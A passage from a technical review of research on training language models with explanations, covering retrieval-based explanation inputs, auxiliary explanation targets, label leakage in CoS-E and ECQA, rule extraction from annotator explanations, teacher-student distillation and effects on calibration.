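Explanations can do harm when no rule in the class can reproduce them. In an example by Altabaa and colleagues, at least one rule gets every answer right, but every rule gets the steps wrong on every input. A learner that minimizes errors in steps and answers combined then has no basis for choosing, because every rule fails on every example. Training on the answers alone would keep the usual guarantee. In practice, a weighted loss reduces this problem because the answers still contribute directly. Still, the example shows how training a model on explanations it cannot reproduce could lead it away from the correct answers.

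Correct explanations can also be hard to learn from if they come from different sources. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers sources that always reach the same answers through different steps, each easy to learn from alone. If two sources divide the questions between them and the learner cannot tell which source would handle a new question, then under cryptographic assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can do meaningfully better than guessing in the worst case. This holds even if each training trace is labeled with its source. The learner can still imitate both sources and produce two candidate traces, one of which is usually correct, so pass@2 on whole traces can be high while accuracy stays at chance.

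An unlabelled mixture of several sources can be just as hard even if each source covers all kinds of questions and a small subset from a single source would be enough. These are worst-case results about constructed problems, and models learn from mixed data in practice. But the results are a reason to care about consistency of style as well as correctness, which matters for datasets with many annotators.

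### Target, input or prior

Hase and Bansal approached the problem from the side of written explanations. They describe training as a search for the model parameters θ that are most probable given inputs X and labels Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

An explanation can enter this formula as part of the target Y, as part of the input X, or through the prior p(θ), which is the preference for some parameters over others before any labels are observed. For example, a developer could change the prior by penalising a model for relying on words that the explanation does not mention.

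The same information can sometimes serve in any of these roles. In a simple regression, for example, a teacher can move the student's estimate to any value by adding one well-chosen data point, which is a target, or by changing the prior directly. The choice matters more with language models. In a 2022 literature review, Hase and Bansal found no improvement in accuracy from using free-text explanations as targets. The successes they knew of on language tasks used explanations as inputs, except for one method that reduced each explanation to an unordered set of words. Their review predates most work on explanations written by large models.

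Their own method uses retrieved training explanations as inputs. A retriever scores every stored explanation against the question, and a classifier reads the question and the best matches. During training, the classifier never sees a question's own explanation, because it could reveal the label.

### Counting integers

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task to control what the explanations contained. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one integer occurs more often than another. The first integer, the index, determines two candidate pairs, and the second, the indicator, selects which pair to compare. In their example, the sequence begins with 962 and 1, and its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). Index 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and indicator 1 selects the first pair. The sequence has two 80s and one 40, so the label is 1. The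 index corresponds to a question's topic, and the explanation supplies background knowledge about that topic.

The training set had 5,000 sequences with 500 indices, ten sequences for each. A RoBERTa classifier without explanations reached about 62 percent accuracy, because it had to infer from the labels which integers each index stood for. It reached 87 percent with ten times as many labelled sequences, and over 98 percent with the original 5,000 sequences and retrieved explanations. So in this task an explanation raised accuracy more than nine additional labelled examples did.

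Variations on the task showed what this success depended on. When there were few indices, each with hundreds of sequences, the classifier inferred the rules from the labels without explanations. When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the sequences, so that nothing easily linked a sequence to its explanation, accuracy with retrieval fell from 98.6 to 54.7 percent. Explanations with small random errors still helped, but accuracy was only about 92 percent even with perfect retrieval. Training the retriever and the classifier together from the start failed, because each can learn only if the other is already reasonably good.

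In another variation, the explanation contained only the two integers to count. Accuracy was only about 75 percent, even though a person would see this as the clearest possible instruction. A model gets the same score by answering 1 whenever either candidate pair would justify it. Hase and Bansal point out that the model isn't told to count those two integers. It receives a sequence with two more numbers at the end and has to learn from the labels what they mean. Full explanations also failed when the two pairs always agreed in training, because the model then couldn't learn from the labels which pair mattered. Explanations directed the model to the real cause only if it had already learned from the labels how to interpret them.

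Hase and Bansal infer six conditions for retrieved explanations to help:

1. The model can work out relevant facts, or what the task is, better from the input and the explanation than from the input alone.
2. Some easily computed feature links the input to the right explanations.
3. Explanations written for some examples are relevant to others.
4. The classifier knows how to interpret the explanations, or can learn it from the data.
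5. The classifier is good enough before the retriever starts to learn.
6. The retriever is good enough before the classifier starts to learn.

Conditions 2, 5 and 6 concern retrieval, while the other three plausibly apply to any use of explanations. Condition 3, for instance, is much harder to meet in e-CARE, where each explanation covers about 1.6 questions, than in the counting task, where each covers ten sequences.

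### The null result on real data

Hase and Bansal then applied the method to three existing datasets. The e-SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the SemEval and TACRED task is to name the relation between two marked phrases. The table shows the results with each full training set.

| Dataset | Training examples | Explanations | Accuracy without retrieval (%) | Accuracy with retrieval (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
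|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 | +0.35 (±0.79) |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 203 | 76.94 | 76.91 | −0.03 (±2.24) |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 169 | 88.29 | 88.59 | +0.30 (±0.71) |

They also tried smaller training sets, making nine comparisons in all. The differences ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points and averaged about +0.3, and none was statistically significant. In contrast, doubling the labelled TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the baseline by 1.28 points. With full training sets, the intervals exclude a gain much above 1 point on e-SNLI and TACRED but allow a gain of 2 points on SemEval.

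Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one of the six conditions fails on these datasets, but could not determine which. The explanations suggest some candidates. One from e-SNLI reads "Not all babies are blonde," a fact that a pretrained model hardly needs to be given. Those for the relation datasets describe wording, such as the phrase "s husband" between the two names, which a model can learn from labelled examples. The experiment tested explanations only as inputs, so it is not direct evidence about using them as auxiliary targets.

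### Agents that predict explanations

Explanations as targets did better in reinforcement learning. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), agents in simulated environments learned to predict descriptions and explanations as well as choose actions. One task was to pick the odd one out among several objects. The reward showed only whether a choice was right, and agents without explanations struggled to learn which relation between the objects mattered, but predicting explanations helped agents learn it.

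The paper also used ambiguous training, in which the correct object stood out in several properties at once, such as colour and shape, so following either property earned the same reward. If the explanations mentioned only one property, the agents tended to follow it in a later test where the properties pointed to different objects. In the counting task, explanations failed to resolve this kind of ambiguity. The agents' explanations were short, always true, and named the relevant property directly, so to predict them the agents had to represent the information they needed to choose correctly. Few sentences in human datasets are so closely connected to the decision.

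### Assumptions that prose rarely meets

The positive theorems mostly assume that the steps are correct and complete and that the learner can reproduce them. Human explanations often don't meet these conditions. Altabaa and colleagues note that people make errors when they write out steps, and account for such errors in one of their lower bounds on the number of examples. Even experts routinely skip steps in prose, but Joshi, Magen and colleagues leave missing steps to future work. The theorems also describe a learner that starts with no information beyond the class of possible rules, whereas a pretrained model may already have learned what the explanation contains.

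A conceptual explanation also differs from a trace because it can leave out the reasoning steps. "Copper is a good thermal conductor" is a premise, without the steps that lead from it to burnt fingers. In the 8-bit parity problem, the equivalent would be "Positions 1, 3, 4 and 7 count." This sentence has infinite information by the measure of Altabaa and colleagues, since one example reveals the entire rule. A learner that understood it could solve every later problem. But because the sentence is the same for every input, a network trained to write it as an auxiliary target could memorise it and still be unable to compute parity.

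## Experiments with human-written explanations

Hase and Bansal tested written explanations as inputs that a classifier retrieves. Between 2018 and 2023, other researchers tested other ways of using explanations, on textual inference and question answering. The models were recurrent networks or early Transformers with at most 11 billion parameters, and none wrote a long reasoning trace. The results are still useful because people wrote the explanations and most of the experiments include a label-only baseline.

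### Textual inference with e-SNLI

In textual inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs. Annotators saw the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote a sentence using them. In one pair, the premise describes an adult who holds a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The annotator explained the contradiction by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

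Some annotators only filled in a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]." Camburu and colleagues had 11 percent of the explanations rewritten for this reason. They then graded a sample of 1,000 and found an error rate of 9.6 percent overall and 19.6 percent for entailment, where annotators often justified only part of the hypothesis.

A network given only the hypothesis predicted the right label for 66 of 100 test pairs, using accidental cues in the wording, but it wrote a correct explanation for only about 7. This gave some reason to expect that learning to explain would help by pushing a model to compare the two sentences in each pair.

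The baseline was InferSent, a recurrent network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and classifies the pair. For the second model, Camburu and colleagues added a component that writes the explanation from the same numbers, making the explanation an auxiliary target with a λ of 0.4. Over five seeds, the label-only model averaged 84.01 percent accuracy (standard deviation 0.25) and the model with explanations averaged 83.96 percent (0.26). The difference is uncertain by about 1 point because of variation between seeds and the limited number of test pairs, so a gain as large as the 1.55 points in the e-CARE experiment is unlikely here.

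The second model also explained its answers badly. It labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only 35 percent of its explanations for those 80 were right.

Camburu and colleagues tested the strict version of explain-then-answer, in which one network wrote the explanation and a second predicted the label from that text alone. Accuracy fell to 81.59 percent (0.45). Giving the writing network an attention mechanism, which lets it look back at individual words, raised the share of correct explanations from 50 to 64 percent, but accuracy only reached 81.71 percent (0.36). The second network recovered the label from human explanations 96.83 percent of the time, so the weak part was the network that wrote the explanations.

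The best evidence for explanations came from reusing InferSent's sentence representations on ten other tasks, such as judging opinions and detecting paraphrases. Training with explanations significantly improved results on four tasks and significantly worsened them on one. A control model that learned to reproduce the two sentences instead of explaining the label did worse than the baseline on six tasks and better on two, so the benefit did not come just from learning to write text. But the gains were small (on opinion polarity, from 88.46 to 88.78 percent), and with this many comparisons a few could be significant by chance. When Camburu and colleagues tested the models on two other inference datasets without further training, explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

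### WT5 and the removal of explanations

InferSent started with little knowledge of language, and a pretrained model might make better use of explanations. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5, a pretrained Google model that reads and writes text. The model learned to write an answer followed by an explanation when the word "explain" preceded the question, and only an answer otherwise. The largest version reached 92.3 percent on e-SNLI, compared with a previous best of 91.6, but it was also far larger than earlier models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations.

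In a second experiment, Narang and colleagues kept all the labels but removed more and more of the explanations. As the number of explanations fell from about 549,000 to 100, accuracy on e-SNLI stayed roughly constant. If training on the explanations had helped the model classify, removing 99.98 percent of them should have lowered its accuracy.

Narang and colleagues report this result as a curve without repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be invisible. With half a million labels, a large pretrained model may also have little left to learn from anything else. Accuracy also stayed constant on CoS-E, where this second concern is weaker because the question-answering dataset has fewer than 10,000 training questions.

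T5's explanations got only slightly worse when it was trained on only 100 e-SNLI explanations. They still matched the reference wording better than those of the best earlier system, which was trained on the full dataset. T5 could apparently already write such sentences and needed examples mainly to learn the format.

### CoS-E and the CAGE method

A much larger gain came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with three options per question. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a collection of one explanation for each of 7,610 training and 950 development questions.

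For their method, CAGE, Rajani and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, to generate the human explanation given the question and the options but not the answer. They then trained BERT to choose an option given the question and GPT's explanation. GPT also generates the explanations for new questions, so people don't need to write them. Rajani and colleagues compared CAGE with several other ways of using explanations, all with BERT as the classifier.

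| Explanations in training | Explanations in use | Accuracy on development questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63.8 |
| Human | None | 65.5 |
| Written by GPT (CAGE) | Written by GPT | 72.6 |
| Human, sharing no word with any option | Same kind | 67.6 |
| Human | Human | 89.8 |

Rajani and colleagues describe CAGE as a 10-point improvement over the previous best system. This compares CAGE's 64.7 percent accuracy on the separate test set with 54.8 percent for GPT answering directly, so it includes any advantage of BERT over GPT as a classifier. The gain over label-only BERT is 8.8 points. That is about four standard errors with 950 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it, but they do not report how much accuracy varies between seeds. Using human explanations only during training added 1.7 points, which is less than one standard error.

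The 8.8-point gain is also hard to attribute to the human explanations. CAGE adds a second pretrained model, GPT, and its sentences can contain anything it learned before it was trained on CoS-E. They can also contain GPT's guess at the answer, since 43 percent of them mention at least one of the options. BERT may therefore do better because the two models learned different things. A control in which GPT supplies only its preferred option would help test this, but Rajani and colleagues do not report one.

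The gain disappeared on a later, harder version of CommonsenseQA with five options. CAGE scored 55.7 percent on its test set, while label-only BERT scored 56.7. Training with human explanations but testing without them gave 58.2 percent, again only 1.5 points above label-only BERT. In many of CAGE's errors, GPT's explanation contained the right answer but BERT chose another option. Adding explanations also lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 0.3 points on two tests based on stories and videos, for which GPT wrote the explanations without further fine-tuning.

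### Label leakage

A deployed system could not reach the 89.8 percent in the last row of the table, because the people who wrote those explanations knew the answers. This can cause label leakage, where the wording of an explanation gives away the answer and a reader can find it without solving the problem.

One CoS-E question asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The options are Mildred's coffee shop, Mexico, diner, kitchen and canteen, and the explanation is "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country." A model can pick Mexico by finding the option that also occurs in the explanation, without using the question or any knowledge of coffee or geography. This matching quickly lowers the loss during training, which leaves little signal for learning anything harder, and it stops working once the explanations are removed.

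Explanations can also leak the answer without mentioning it. In e-SNLI, "doesn't mean" is typical of explanations for the neutral label, which is one reason a network could recover 96.83 percent of the labels from the explanations alone.

In CoS-E, 58 percent of the explanations contain the right answer. When Rajani and colleagues used only explanations that shared no word with any option, the advantage over label-only BERT fell from 26.0 points to 3.8. Only 23 percent of the explanations met this condition, so part of the drop may come from having fewer of them.

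Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, separated leakage from useful content. One of them sorted all 1,221 explanations for the five-option development questions by hand, and others checked a sample. They then trained T5-base (about 220 million parameters) to answer questions with the explanation as input. The same model trained on labels alone, without explanations, scored 57.0 percent over all the questions.

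| Content of the explanation | Example | Share of CoS-E (%) | Accuracy with explanations in training and use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge, no leak | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" | 4.8 | 71.2 |
| Background knowledge and leak | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" | 6.7 | 97.6 |
| Leak only | "discount shop retail shop" | 44.8 | 96.3 |
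| Neither | "This word is most relevant" | 43.7 | 58.0 |

Explanations that leaked the answer without adding knowledge, such as "discount shop retail shop", brought the model to almost the same accuracy as those that did both. Explanations that did neither left it close to the label-only score. With explanations that added knowledge without leaking the answer, such as the one about the punctured basketball, the model scored 71.2 percent (first row). This suggests that knowledge can help without leakage, but the result comes from only 59 questions and has a standard error of about 6 points. Those questions may also have been easier or harder than average.

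Sun and colleagues emphasise a 47 percent gain on these 59 questions from including just 5 percent of the explanations in training. This is a relative increase, from 40.7 to 59.9 percent accuracy. The 40.7 percent belongs to a model that trained without explanations and was then tested with them, which lowered its accuracy. On the full set, such a model scored 46.1 percent with explanations and 57.0 percent without. The 59.9 percent is therefore hardly better than ordinary label-only performance.

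After training with an explanation in every input, T5-base scored 48.2 percent when it had to answer without one, 8.8 points below the label-only model. Rajani and colleagues found a small gain for BERT in the same setup. Neither group reports repeated runs for this comparison, and the cause of the disagreement is unknown, but T5's loss is much larger than BERT's gain.

### General statements that do not leak

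Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test with QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about how quantities relate. One question is whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. It comes with the statement that a denser substance weighs more than the same volume of a less dense one. This is a conceptual explanation, like the one about copper, and a reader must still work out that bricks are denser than feathers.

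T5-base trained only on labels answered 70.9 percent of the questions correctly. When it also received the statements as input during both training and inference, its accuracy rose to 81.5 percent. Unlike most of the gains on CoS-E, this gain probably came from the model applying the knowledge in the explanations.

The model needed many examples to learn to use the statements. When only 5 to 30 percent of the training questions came with a statement, accuracy stayed between 67.9 and 71.5 percent, about the same as the baseline. After full training with statements, accuracy without them was 64.7 percent, so the model had learned to use general knowledge supplied with the question but had not learned the knowledge itself.

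### ECQA and the quality of annotation

CoS-E's explanations were poor even apart from leakage. Narang and colleagues found the explanation "american horror comedy film directed" attached to a question whose answer was "cooties." Their raters judged that only 16 percent of the CoS-E explanations supported the answer, compared with 78 percent for e-SNLI. So the weak results on CoS-E might be due to bad data.

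In 2021, Aggarwal and colleagues published ECQA, a new set of explanations for the five-option questions. Annotators explained why the correct option is right and each of the others is wrong. The explanations average 64 tokens, compared with 9 in CoS-E. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) treats ECQA as a replacement for CoS-E, which it describes as too noisy.

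*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) includes examples from CoS-E and ECQA. One question asks what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, and the answer is "meow." The CoS-E explanation, "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal," is true but irrelevant. ECQA has a relevant explanation, "A cat can meow but cannot see the king," but it leaks the answer.

In a comparison on 120 questions, Sun and colleagues' raters found background knowledge in 86 percent of the ECQA explanations and 30 percent of the CoS-E ones. They also found that 83 percent of the ECQA explanations leaked the answer, compared with 43 percent for CoS-E. Leakage is hard to avoid when an explanation covers every option and says which one is right.

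Another cue in ECQA is that every explanation discusses the correct option first. T5-base learned to rely on this order, scoring 97.8 percent on unshuffled explanations but 76.3 percent when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences. When they also shuffled the training explanations, accuracy on shuffled test explanations rose to 96.6 percent. Shuffling removed the order cue but not the leaks in the wording. Without explanations at test time, the model trained on shuffled explanations scored 38.1 percent, 19 points below the label-only model.

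Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, tested whether the better explanations worked as targets by training T5-base to produce the explanation along with the answer. Accuracy fell from 69.5 to 64.6 percent on the three-option version of CoS-E and from 57.2 to 51.3 percent on ECQA. They trained only one model for each setup, so the variation between seeds is unknown. Still, careful annotation did not prevent the drop in accuracy. One possible reason is that the ECQA explanations are long and can dominate the training loss.

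Yao and colleagues then compared five datasets with explanations as inputs. They proposed a score for how helpful a set of explanations is, TREU, which adds two differences in accuracy:

TREU = (A_EE − A_LL) + (A_LE − A_LL)

The first letter after A shows whether the model was trained on inputs with explanations (E) or without them (L), and the second shows which kind of input it was given in use. The first difference measures how much explanations help a model trained with them, and the second how much they help a model trained without them. The table gives the results for T5-base and the share of the label-only model's errors that explanations removed, calculated from A_LL and A_EE. ComVE asks which of two sentences is against common sense.

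| Dataset | Label-only, A_LL (%) | Explanations in use only, A_LE (%) | Explanations in both, A_EE (%) | TREU | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2 | 74.6 | 98.9 | 0.591 | 97 |
| CoS-E, five options | 60.8 | 61.0 | 80.3 | 0.197 | 50 |
| CoS-E, three options | 69.5 | 64.5 | 87.8 | 0.133 | 60 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7 | 67.6 | 98.1 | −0.157 | 80 |
| ComVE | 88.0 | 52.7 | 94.9 | −0.284 | 58 |

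Yao and colleagues found the same ranking with BART, another language model, and took this as a sign that TREU measures the quality of the explanations. But a high score can come from explanations that add knowledge or from ones that leak the answer, and ECQA, whose explanations leak most often, ranks first. Scores also tend to be higher for datasets that are hard without explanations, because a model that already scores 90.7 percent cannot gain 40 points. If the datasets are ranked by the share of errors that explanations remove, e-SNLI moves from fourth place to second.

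The negative scores come from models that had never seen explanations in training. On neutral e-SNLI pairs, these models' accuracy fell by more than 40 points when explanations were included in the input. Yao and colleagues suspect that negations such as "does not imply" caused the drop, but they did not test this. After training with explanations, the models handled all three labels.

Yao and colleagues also varied how much of the CoS-E and ECQA training data they used, from 10 to 100 percent. When the model was given explanations in both training and inference, its accuracy changed little with the amount of data. They conclude that the model was learning to rely on the explanation it was given rather than acquiring the knowledge in the explanations.

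### Turning explanations into rules

Explanations had a much larger effect in an experiment where the final model neither read nor wrote them. *Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied reading comprehension, where the model must find the words in a paragraph that answer a question. Annotators wrote explanations in a semi-structured form that a program could convert into rules.

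For the question "When was Queen Victoria's funeral held?", the annotator marks "funeral" as X and "held" as Y, then describes their positions. In the question, X comes shortly after "when was" and Y directly after X. In the paragraph, X is at most three words to the left of Y, and the answer, which should be a date, comes directly after "on". A parser translates the annotator's description into a small program, which Ye and colleagues keep only if it answers the original question correctly.

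The program then searches a large collection of unanswered questions. For "When was independence declared?" it sets X to "independence" and Y to "declared," finds both words in the paragraph, and returns "24 September 1973." A softer version accepts near misses with reduced confidence. If the rule allows a distance of d₀ words and the actual distance d₁ is greater, the confidence is

P = max(1 − ¼ · ((d₁ − d₀) / (|d₀| + 1))², 0)

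In another paragraph, X is five words from Y, but the rule allows only three. The program still labels the example, with a confidence of 1 − ¼ · (2/4)², or 93.75 percent.

The programs produced 424 exact matches and 1,048 softer ones from 26 explanations. Ye and colleagues trained BERT-large on these matches for SQuAD, a standard reading test. They measured F1 over three seeds, where F1 is the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

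| Training data for BERT-large | F1 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary labels collected in the same 65 minutes | 16.4 |
| Exact matches from 26 explanations | 38.4 (2.4) |
| Exact and softer matches | 42.0 (3.0) |
| All matches and further unlabelled questions, with joint training of the rules | 70.1 (2.6) |

These differences are many times larger than the variation between seeds. However, the method in the last row also used unlabelled questions that the baseline did not, so the fairer comparison is between 16.4 and 42.0. The full method was also unreliable with very few explanations, averaging 44.0 with a standard deviation of 17.7 when given 13. Doubling the number of explanations from 26 to 52 added only half a point.

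Ye and colleagues estimate that using 26 explanations cuts annotation time by a factor of twelve, because matching the 70.1 would take about 1,100 ordinary labels. An answer takes 43 seconds to write, and an answer with an explanation takes 151. But of the 2,065 explanations they collected, they accepted 570, the parser could handle 163, and only 130 reproduced their own answers. At that rate, getting 26 usable explanations takes about 413 attempts. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, that is 17 hours of work, compared with 13 hours for the 1,100 labels. The time saving therefore depends on finding annotators who can write explanations that the parser can handle.

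A model that only learns to imitate written explanations may never connect them with the answers. Here the parser makes that connection, and each explanation becomes about 57 new question-answer pairs, whose labels the final model trains on in the ordinary way. The explanations therefore help as a larger dataset would, though the added data are of somewhat lower quality. In a test with 52 explanations and a different model, training on exact matches gave an F1 of 58.1, while training on the same number of randomly chosen human-labelled examples gave 71.4. Ye and colleagues attribute about 6 points of the gap to wrong labels and about 7 to the narrow range of questions that the rules match.

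Like extra labels, the rules became less useful as the dataset grew. They helped when there were fewer than 5,000 human-labelled examples and made little difference above 10,000. The approach also suits only tasks where the position and form of words help to locate the answer. Rules of this kind could not turn "copper is a good thermal conductor" into labels for new questions. Rules about word positions could also teach a model misleading cues.

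### Conditions that separate gains from null results

None of the experiments that used human explanations as targets found a clear gain in accuracy on the original task. Accuracy showed no clear change for InferSent and T5 on e-SNLI, and it fell for T5-base on CoS-E and ECQA. Neither a larger model nor better annotation changed this. The main exception was a small improvement in InferSent's sentence representations, which appeared on other tasks.

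The gains occurred when the model received information it lacked, in a form it could use. In QuaRTz, that information was a relevant general statement in the input. In CAGE, it was probably knowledge from a second language model, and in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, it was a set of new labels. Leaked answers are also information of this kind, so high accuracy with human explanations in the input is not evidence of better reasoning unless the researchers have checked for leakage.

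Scarce data increases the possible benefit of explanations, but does not seem to be enough to produce one. Hase and Bansal found no gain from retrieved explanations even on reduced training sets, and CoS-E is small compared with e-SNLI. Ye and colleagues did not test their 26 explanations as auxiliary targets, so their experiment cannot show how much of the gain depended on converting them into rules.

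The same gap exists for conceptual explanations. The QuaRTz statements added 10.6 points when every new question came with one, but Sun and colleagues did not train a model to write them as an auxiliary target. Their result therefore applies only where a person or another system can supply the right statement for each question.

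## Experiments with explanations written by models

Since about 2022, most researchers have replaced human annotators with a large language model, which can write tens of thousands of explanations affordably. Having one model write them all may also help, because Joshi, Magen and colleagues found that explanations from a mixture of sources could be hard to learn from.

### Generating and filtering explanations

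Researchers call the large model the teacher and the smaller model that learns from it the student. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A developer takes questions with known answers and prompts the teacher to reason in writing before it answers, without showing it the right answer.
2. A program compares the teacher's final answer with the known one and keeps the text if they match.
3. If they don't match, the teacher tries again, up to a fixed limit.
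4. The student trains on the questions, the surviving explanations and the answers.

The program checks only the answer, so it keeps bad explanations that happen to reach the right one. A faulty calculation rarely produces the right number, but a guess between two options is right half the time. A teacher that made ten independent guesses per question would pass the filter at least once on 99.9 percent of two-option questions (1 − 0.5¹⁰).

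When a teacher model keeps failing to solve a problem, developers often show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, solve the same 935 mathematics problems with and without seeing the answers. They kept only correct solutions and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the copy trained on unaided solutions averaged 95.1 percent over three seeds, and the copy trained on solutions written after seeing the answers averaged 78.9 percent. On 60 harder olympiad problems, the scores were 71.7 and 44.4 percent, respectively.

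The answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 47.4 percent of solutions written towards a known answer, compared with 26.6 percent of unaided solutions. Lee and colleagues deleted only the line that first stated the answer from the early-answer solutions, and training on the edited versions recovered 83 percent of the lost accuracy. Asking the model to reason towards the answer mattered more than showing it the answer. When the prompt only showed the answer, the loss was about 1 point. There was no measurable loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

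This experiment compares two sets of explanations with each other and does not compare training on explanations with training on labels. Even the better set only kept the model at its original level of 95.2 percent. The experiment does show that the correctness filter can miss serious damage, which matters for any study whose explanations came from a model that knew the answers.

### Distilling step-by-step

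In an early success, Hsieh and colleagues prompted PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, to write explanations, using about ten worked examples per task. They then trained T5 models on the labels, with PaLM's explanations as an auxiliary target. The table shows the accuracy of the 220-million-parameter T5 in percent. ANLI is a textual inference test built to be hard for models, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems.

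| Dataset | Label-only | Auxiliary target | Explain-then-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.38 | 89.51 | 88.88 |
| ANLI | 43.58 | 49.58 | 43.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.19 | 63.29 | 61.37 |
| SVAMP | 62.63 | 65.50 | 63.00 |

The same explanations helped on all four datasets when used as an auxiliary target, but made little difference or hurt slightly when the student had to write them before answering. The table omits the spread across seeds, so the gains of about 1 point are less certain than the 6-point gain on ANLI.

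Explanations also reduced the number of labelled examples that T5 needed. With explanations and an eighth of the e-SNLI training set, it did better than T5 trained on the full set with labels alone. To do so on the other datasets, it needed a quarter of the examples on ANLI, three quarters on CommonsenseQA and four fifths on SVAMP.

A teacher model can also write several explanations for each question. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) used between 1 and 64 per question on two arithmetic datasets, and found that this variety made students trained to explain before answering outperform those trained only on labels, at every size tested. Label-only training can't benefit in the same way, because repeating an answer adds no information.

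### Eighteen tasks with LLaMA-2

Much of this early work tested arithmetic, so it was unclear how far the gains extended. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on 18 datasets covering arithmetic, commonsense questions, sentiment and topic, paraphrase, textual inference, word senses, and choosing which of two nouns fills a blank in a sentence.

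GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations without seeing the answers, trying each question up to ten times, until each dataset had 20,000 examples. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to write the explanation and then the answer. They trained another copy on the answers alone, with the same settings. In testing, each model answered every question ten times with some randomness, and its most frequent answer counted as its final answer.

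Accuracy was lower with explanations on 11 of the 18 datasets. It was more than 40 points higher on each of the four arithmetic datasets and also higher on two sets of science exam questions. Accuracy rose by 50.9 points on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

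The 11 losses include very small ones, such as 0.2 points on a set of customer reviews. Zhu and colleagues do not report repeated runs. If chance alone decided the direction on each dataset, 11 or more losses would occur about 24 percent of the time, so the count is weak evidence that explanations usually hurt. The large differences are better evidence that the effect depends on the task.

The arithmetic gains fit the theory of intermediate results, since only the student that writes explanations can calculate step by step. But part of the gap may come from the label-only copy memorising answers. ASDiv, one of the arithmetic datasets, has only 2,305 problems, so 20,000 examples must include almost nine explanations per problem. If the label-only copy trained on the same 20,000 questions, it saw each question with the same answer about 26 times in three passes over the data.

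### Effects on calibration

Zhu and colleagues also measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They took confidence from agreement among the ten sampled answers. If the most frequent answer appeared seven times, the confidence was 0.7. They then sorted the N test questions by confidence into ten bins B₁ to B₁₀ and computed

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

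Here |Bₘ| is the number of questions in bin m, and acc and conf are the bin's average accuracy and confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other 400 have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.5. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.16.

Fine-tuning on labels alone often makes a model overconfident, and explanations reduced this overconfidence on 12 of the 18 datasets. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for the five datasets where they reduced it most. The columns for the original model give its ECE when it answered directly and when it wrote an explanation first.

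| Dataset | Original, direct | Original, explaining | Label-only training | Training with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.180 | 0.082 | 0.581 | 0.037 |
| MultiArith | 0.215 | 0.251 | 0.612 | 0.057 |
| ASDiv | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.501 | 0.063 |
| SVAMP | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.525 | 0.041 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.313 | 0.096 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student model trained only on labels can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more certain of answers it already gets right. When the training data includes explanations, the loss also depends on the long explanation text, so becoming more certain of the answer reduces it less.

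Across the 18 datasets, the change in calibration closely followed the change in accuracy. If ΔECE is the reduction in calibration error and ΔAcc the rise in accuracy, both as fractions, the fitted line is

ΔECE = 0.75 · ΔAcc + 0.046

The correlation is 0.97. According to this line, explanations that leave accuracy unchanged reduce the ECE by 0.046, and calibration gets worse only if accuracy falls by more than about 6 points.

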